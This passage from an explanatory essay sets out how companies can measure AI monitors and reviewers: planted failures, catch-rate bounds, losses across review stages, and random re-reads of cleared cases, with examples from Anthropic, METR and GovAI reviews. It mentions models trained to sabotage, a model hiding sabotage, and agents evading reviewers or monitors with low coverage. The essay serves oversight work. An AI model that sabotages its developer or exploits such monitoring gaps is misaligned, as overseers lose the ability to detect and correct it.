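The company should decide in advance who can reopen a cleared case, who must respond to a finding and by what date. Otherwise, people may agree with the criticism but change nothing.

Anthropic's August report includes Claude Mythos 5's 24-minute review of one of the company's risk assessments. Claude called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed. It also objected that Anthropic had removed an informative incident entirely when it could have removed only the sensitive details. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have merited more detail if there had been time. Anthropic published the report anyway. Readers can see the criticisms, but a reviewer with the power to delay publication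 could have required a correction.

Outside reviewers can put more pressure on a developer, because the prospect of a second review gives it a reason to act on the first. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk in that area. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version as METR's updated review anticipated, and that it would publish a further review if other changes materially affected its opinions.

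Finally, the company should publish the results together with the terms on which the reviewer worked, so that readers can judge the review for themselves. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review. They also say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A reviewer who sees only a report can check whether its argument is coherent, but may not notice an incident that it leaves out.

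The company should publish its definition of a failure for the refund agent, how many cases it left out and why, and how many the reviewer could not decide. Readers will also want the reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate, which the company has to measure.

### Planting known failures

The company can measure the reviewer's catch rate by planting known failures among ordinary cases and counting how many the reviewer flags. The reviewer should not know which cases were planted or how many. The company should also plant sound decisions, including some that look suspicious, to measure false alarms.

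The easiest way to make a seeded failure is to edit a sound decision, for example by changing the purchase date so that a correct refusal becomes wrong. But a reviewer may notice that the new date conflicts with something else in the transcript. Edited cases also leave out mistakes caused by mistaken assumptions in the agent's reasoning, and a reviewer based on the same model is likely to share those assumptions.

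The set should therefore include failures from the model's own live output. The company can give the agent new requests to which the company already knows the right answers, collect the agent's wrong answers, and have the reviewer judge them under the conditions of the real audit. This matters most if the audit takes place in the original conversation, because a test that inserts old actions into a conversation can hide most of a model's leniency toward work it has just produced.

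Suppose that the reviewer catches every seeded failure. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If it misses a share *m* of all failures, the chance that it catches *n* independent seeded failures in a row is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

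The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no misses in 30 seeded failures, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 10%. With none in 300, the limit is about 1%. One miss raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

The approximation is poor for very small tests, where the exact limit is $1-0.05^{1/n}$. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company openly, and a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. But with only three saboteurs and two harmless models, the miss rate could still be as high as 63% and the false alarm rate as high as 78%. The audit can probably catch an open saboteur, but the test can't show how reliably,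 and a model that hid its sabotage would be harder to catch.

These limits apply only to failures similar to the seeded ones. Seeding the same wrong date 300 times is closer to running one test than 300.

The seeded failures also have to go through every stage of the review. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag planted attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer, since later filters can discard flagged attacks. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything its employees have independently flagged, but this is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle cases if the employees notice only obvious ones.

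The August report gives some of the missing figures. According to thezvi, Anthropic's second-stage filters cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases they also threw out most of the real detections.

Losses at each stage multiply. Imagine that a monitor receives 25% of an agent's transcripts and flags 90% of the failures in them. A filter then keeps 40% of those flags, and the people who read them recognise 90% of the failures that remain. The catch rate for the whole review is

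$$0.25 \times 0.90 \times 0.40 \times 0.90 = 0.081$$

or about 8%, even though the company could truthfully advertise a monitor that catches 90%. Coverage alone can decide the result. The blog commentary on Anthropic's report notes that the cybersecurity incidents behind the company's higher risk rating all happened in traffic of which the monitors sampled only 0.2%.

GovAI recommends publishing the share of outputs that the monitors cover, the share of planted attacks that reach a person, and the share of those that the person escalates. It also wants companies to make the planted attacks realistic and to report how long detection takes. Even a reviewer that catches everything is of limited use if it reports a data theft two weeks later.

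The company also needs people to look for ways past the reviewer, because a fixed set of seeded failures can't show how the reviewer would do against an agent that was trying to evade it. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring system this way and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

### Re-reading cleared cases

Seeded failures cover only the kinds of failure that someone has already seen or thought of. To look for others, the company should have someone else read a random sample of the cases that the reviewer cleared. Staff in the Gujarat pollution experiment did much the same when they repeated some of the auditors' readings. Mixing in a few flagged cases without telling the second reader helps, because people who expect to find nothing may read less carefully.

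Suppose the reviewer flagged 100 refund decisions that people then confirmed as failures, and cleared 10,000 others. The company re-reads 300 of the cleared cases, chosen at random, and finds six failures. That is 2% of the sample, which implies about 200 failures among all 10,000. The reviewer therefore caught 100 of about 300 failures, or roughly 33%.

If *F* is the number of confirmed failures that the reviewer flagged, *N* the number of cleared cases, *n* the number re-read and *k* the number of failures found among them, the estimate is

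$$\text{catch rate} \approx \frac{F}{F + N\frac{k}{n}}$$

The estimate is rough because it rests on only six failures. A standard 95% interval for the share of failures among the cleared cases runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, or roughly 92 to 429 missed failures. The catch rate could therefore be from about 19% to 52%. If the company re-read 1,200 cases and found 24 failures, the estimated catch rate would still be 33%, but the range would narrow to about 25% to 43%.

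Even a sample with no failures can leave a lot of doubt about the reviewer's catch rate. By the same 3/*n* rule, if a sample of 300 cleared cases contains no failures, up to about 1% of all cleared cases could still be failures. That would be 100 cases, as many as the reviewer caught, so its catch rate could be as low as 50%.

The people who re-read the cases also miss some failures. If they notice only 80% of them, the six they found suggest that those cases contained about 7.5. The estimate of missed failures then rises to 250, and the catch rate falls to 29%.

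Re-reading a larger share of the cases that the reviewer nearly flagged can make the work more efficient, but the company must then estimate the number of failures in each group separately. Suppose it re-reads 150 of 1,000 nearly flagged cases and finds five failures, and re-reads 150 of the other 9,000 cleared cases and finds one. It would estimate about 33 failures in the first group and 60 in the second, for a total of 93. Treating all 300 cases as one random sample would wrongly give an estimate of 200.

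### Anthropic's review of contractor conversations

The August report also describes a large retrospective review where these methods apply. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms that contractors used to give the company feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, but Anthropic still had transcripts it could search later.

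Claude Sonnet 5 screened what the contractors had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers to test a model. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

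The 30 extra transcripts came from red-teaming and were not a sample of cleared conversations. Sonnet 5 had apparently flagged them. They can help show whether real misuse was mislabeled as "red-teaming", but even if none turned up in the 30, there could still be up to about 35 such cases among the 378.

Neither The Next Web nor the blog commentary mentions anyone reading a conversation that Sonnet 5 had not flagged. Staff may have done so, but without the results, readers can't calculate what share of misuse Sonnet 5 caught. According to the published figures, staff saw no clear misuse in the 62 transcripts. This doesn't show that the other conversations contained none, because a screen that missed 95% of misuse could have produced the same figures as one that missed 5%.

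Anthropic also argues, without relying on the screen, that the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it thinks building such a weapon would take sustained help. But thezvi objects that someone may be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single conversation could solve.

Settling the matter by re-reading a random sample would take a lot of work. If staff read 300 random exchanges and found no misuse, the upper limit on the misuse rate would still be 1%, or 1.3 million harmful exchanges. To lower that limit to 100 harmful exchanges, they would have to read about four million.

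Seeded failures would work much better here, and the red-teaming exercises may already have supplied them. If Anthropic knows which of those conversations sought dangerous biological information, it can count how many Sonnet 5 flagged. If the screen flagged 378 of them, its catch rate would be 90% if there were 420 such conversations, but only 10% if there were 3,780. Red-teamers may ask more bluntly than people trying to hide their intentions, so Anthropic would also need subtler examples.

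Anthropic reopened an earlier finding because of the gap. In February it had rated the risk from its models as very low, but it now considers that risk to have been low. It also concluded that similar undiscovered problems are more likely than it had thought.

### The least review for each use

A review that is good enough for a draft email may be useless for deciding whether a model is safe to release. The developer's own staff have a stake in the result of a release decision. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) addressed this by publishing *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* alongside an internal review and an independent one by METR. An outside reviewer can do more if it has access to the underlying evidence and the developer can't block its conclusions.

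The table gives the minimum review for each use, roughly in order of how much harm a missed failure could do. These minimums are judgements based on the evidence, and no experiment has established exact cut-offs. A decision needs more than the minimum if it is hard to reverse or if the people it affects may never find out about it.

| Use | Example | Least review |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting aid | A person edits an email before sending it | Self-critique in the same conversation |
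| Reversible work that a test can check | An agent fixes a bug in a program | Tests based on the requirements, followed by a review in a fresh context |
| Sorting old cases | A model chooses which of 100,000 chats people should read | One model in a fresh context, with seeded failures and a re-read sample of the cleared chats |
| Decisions about individuals | An agent refuses a loan or a benefit | A different model, with people checking its flags and a sample of cleared cases, and a person who can reopen a case on appeal |
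| Agents with access to sensitive systems | An agent manages a company's servers | Records the agent cannot alter, a strong reviewer from another developer that reads with and without the reasoning, and seeded attacks that go through every stage |
| Investigating a serious incident | An agent breaks into an outside system | Outside investigators who have the full transcripts, can rerun the model and can interview staff |
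| Safety sign-off | A developer decides whether to release a powerful model | An internal review and an outside one with access to the underlying evidence and no developer veto, using a self-audit only as a source of leads |
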